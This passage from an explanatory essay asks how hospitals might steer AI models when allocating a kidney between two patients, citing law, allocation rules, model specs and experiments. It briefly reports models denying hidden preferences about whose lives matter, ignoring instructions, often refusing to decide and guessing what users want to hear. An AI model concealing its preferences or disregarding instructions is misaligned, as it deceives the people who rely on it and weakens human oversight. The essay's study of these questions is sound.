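German law is stricter about comparing lives. Engel and colleagues report that, under its constitutional doctrine, human dignity bars the state from weighing lives against each other. The Constitutional Court therefore struck down a law that let the government shoot down a hijacked aircraft to save people on the ground. Common-law courts have disagreed about whether necessity can justify killing an innocent person. The American court in *United States v. Holmes* (1842) accepted that it can, but the English court in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884) rejected that reasoning.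 These cases concern killing some people to save others, so they don't directly settle which of two patients a hospital should save.

Organ-allocation rules are more specific. The kidney system that the United States adopted in 2014 gives children some priority. For adults, it estimates survival after a transplant from age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier organ transplant. The 20% of patients with the best estimates get priority for the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest. The British scheme of 2019 also uses age, but partly to match patients with donors, so it deducts points when their ages are far apart. Neither system gives points for dependents.

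These rules would treat our two patients differently from how the survey respondents would. Neither system would take the child into account. The American system would tend to favour the 35-year-old for the best kidneys even if a doctor expected both patients to benefit equally, because its formula estimates survival partly from age. The British system might give a kidney from a 65-year-old donor to the 65-year-old patient.

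One obvious weakness of adopted rules is that they don't settle every case. Under Colorado's draft triage guidelines, a hospital could break a tie in favour of the 35-year-old if that patient were a child's sole caregiver, but not if a partner could take over. The expected life-years are equal, so the second case would probably end in a random draw. A model needs to know whether the patient is the sole caregiver, and many hospitals have no rule as detailed as Colorado's.

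The other weakness is that an official body can adopt a bad rule. The Seattle dialysis committee would have rejected the 65-year-old because it excluded everyone over 45. But patients can read a published rule, challenge it and press for a better one. Preferences hidden inside a model are much harder to challenge. Gandhi and Balas needed more than 30,000 choices to measure GPT-5's.

For a hospital that lets a model influence real decisions, an adopted rule is the most defensible of these targets. The others require someone to decide which public to survey, which answers to discard, which doctors to copy or how to break a tie, and someone must be accountable for those decisions too. Surveys and clinicians can inform the rule without the model having to imitate them.

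### A lottery or a human decision

If two patients have equal claims, a lottery gives each the same chance, and nobody has to declare one life more valuable. It also prevents any prejudice the model learned in training from affecting the choice between them.

Engel and colleagues criticize judges who avoid hard cases in this way, arguing that they stay morally clean at the expense of the people whose lives are at stake. They cite the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined a judge responding to a moral dilemma by doing nothing or flipping a coin, and said that the legal system doesn't permit such methods. A defender of lotteries can reply that a draw is a reasoned decision when the claims are equal. The disagreement over our two patients is about whether their claims are equal. Anyone who thinks the child's loss matters will think an even draw ignores a good reason to favor the child.

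A model could instead pass the case to a person. Many people would welcome this, since studies that Engel and colleagues cite found that people prefer a human judge even when they know a machine is more accurate. A refusal to choose also alerts a human decision-maker that the case is hard, as Engel and colleagues note, but an adviser that refuses too often isn't much use.

Referral does not guarantee independent judgement, however. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) write in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* that a human judge supervising an AI assistant "can only do so much" to keep out its biases. A tired doctor who sees "recommended: patient A" may simply agree. The hospital could reduce this risk by having the model list the relevant facts and the arguments for each patient without recommending either, much as an Overton model would. The order and choice of facts could still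 favour one patient, so someone would have to test the summaries too.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

Companies that train models have published general guidance that bears on such choices. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), its public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds an application, then the user's. A hospital that builds its own triage software is the developer, so it could tell the model which allocation rule to apply. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model should comply.

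Under the 2025 version, models without such an instruction were supposed to answer most moral questions by giving relevant context, such as laws and social norms, without taking a stance. In another example, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the model flips an imaginary coin in the approved reply. That is harmless in a debate, but a model that allocated a single treatment slot this way would be choosing at random who lives.

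OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version groups its guidance under five values, which ask models to be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and show care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms. These two requirements could conflict in our case, because the child is clearly affected but the norms of organ allocation exclude dependents from consideration.

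*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a more decisive passage on who should choose, according to which a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement. This counts against a model applying its own view of fair innings or parenthood, however well reasoned. Mowshowitz also reports that the ranking of instructions is basically unchanged, so a hospital's rule would still take precedence over the model's defaults.

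Under another default, the model may take a particular perspective when a user asks for it, but not because it guesses that the user wants to hear it. GPT-5-mini may have acted on a similar guess in the caregiver experiment by Gibson and colleagues, where a fact counted for far more when it arrived in a second message. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the guidance.

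OpenAI's reason for leaving moral questions to others, given in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, is that training models to obey instructions according to its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But a model with no official view can still have preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, inferred GPT-4o's priorities from many forced choices and found that it valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. The same model may deny having this preference when asked directly.

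Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for Claude, relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles of action. Chandak and colleagues quote several values it lists for models to weigh, including "individual wellbeing" and "equal and fair treatment of all individuals". These values don't determine which of our two patients should be treated. Equal treatment could mean an equal chance of treatment today, which favours a lottery, or an equal opportunity to live a full life, which favours the 35-year-old.

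Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the OpenAI document is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A worked example with two patients and one kidney would be more informative.

### How far instructions can move a model

A hospital that has chosen a target still has to get the model to follow it. The simplest method is to tell the model which moral view to apply. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim tested this with 41 versions of the trolley problem and similar dilemmas, in which saving several people usually means sacrificing one. They first compared three OpenAI models with people and found the models considerably more utilitarian. They then told the models to decide on utilitarian or deontological grounds, or to balance the two.

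GPT-3.5 responded to the instructions but often refused to decide. GPT-4 essentially ignored the deontological instruction. The newer o3-mini followed that instruction but did not balance the two views when told to.

The published version of the study added four models from other companies (abstract reproduced in Roth, 2026, *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*). Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people's answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to the instructions. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo were strongly utilitarian and responded little to them. Engel and colleagues conclude that, for now, such instructions can't fully align a model with the views of the population or its legislators.

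Many allocation policies need the model to balance competing concerns. A hospital might want the child's loss to count, but not enough to override a large difference in benefit. An instruction to "balance both concerns" leaves the model to decide how much the loss should count, while a numerical rule specifies it. When Wu and Xiao gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a formula with a weight for each fact, it followed the formula almost without error. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that hospitals should state the weights as well as the principle.

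### How far training can move a model

Training on examples doesn't require anyone to write down a rule. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on choices from the 132 people who had each chosen between kidney patients 40 times, adjusting only a limited set of added parameters. They trained the models on each person's first 30 choices and tested them on the last 10, for a total of 1,320 predictions. The models weren't told who had made each choice.

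| Chooser | Correct before training | Correct after training | After training, with a coin option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| Small neural network | – | 77% | 67% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | 64% |

Before training, the models did little better than chance at choosing between two patients. After training, they chose patients with fewer dependents less often, as people do, so training can change how much weight models give to dependents in particular. Size wasn't the main factor, since Qwen outperformed a Gemma model almost twice as large.

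The decision tree in the last row weakens the case for using a language model. The tree is a flowchart of simple questions, such as whether one patient is much older than the other. It correctly predicted about 12 more of the 1,320 answers than Qwen did. A hospital committee could also read the whole tree and change any step it disliked, whereas nobody can inspect a fine-tuned language model in the same way.

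Picking the model with the highest accuracy favors the majority's choice, even if the aim was to preserve disagreement. If 80% of people would choose the parent, a model that always chooses the parent agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time. A model that chooses the parent at random 80% of the time matches the spread of opinion, but agrees with a randomly chosen person only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

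When the fine-tuned models had a third option, to flip a coin, they learned to choose it, but mostly on the wrong questions, as described earlier. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that training may have to target the full distribution of answers to each question rather than a single answer.

Mazeika and colleagues wanted a model to share the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group of people selected by lot to represent the population and discuss a contested issue. They simulated an assembly by drawing up profiles from US census data and having a language model answer as each citizen. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the distribution of answers, training it to give each answer as often as the simulated assembly did.

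The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions held back from training, and its political bias fell. But the score only measures agreement with the majority, so it doesn't show how well the model reproduced the assembly's divisions. The questions also covered outcomes of all kinds, and few were about medicine.

The bigger doubt is about the citizens, because no real person took part and the model may have learned another model's idea of what Americans think. This is a particular risk for age, where personas were misleading in the Moral Machine study by Kim and colleagues. A real assembly could discuss our two patients, hear from doctors and people of both ages, and agree on a written rule for how much a dependent child should count. A hospital could then apply that rule with a short formula, using the language model only to find the relevant facts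 in each patient's record.
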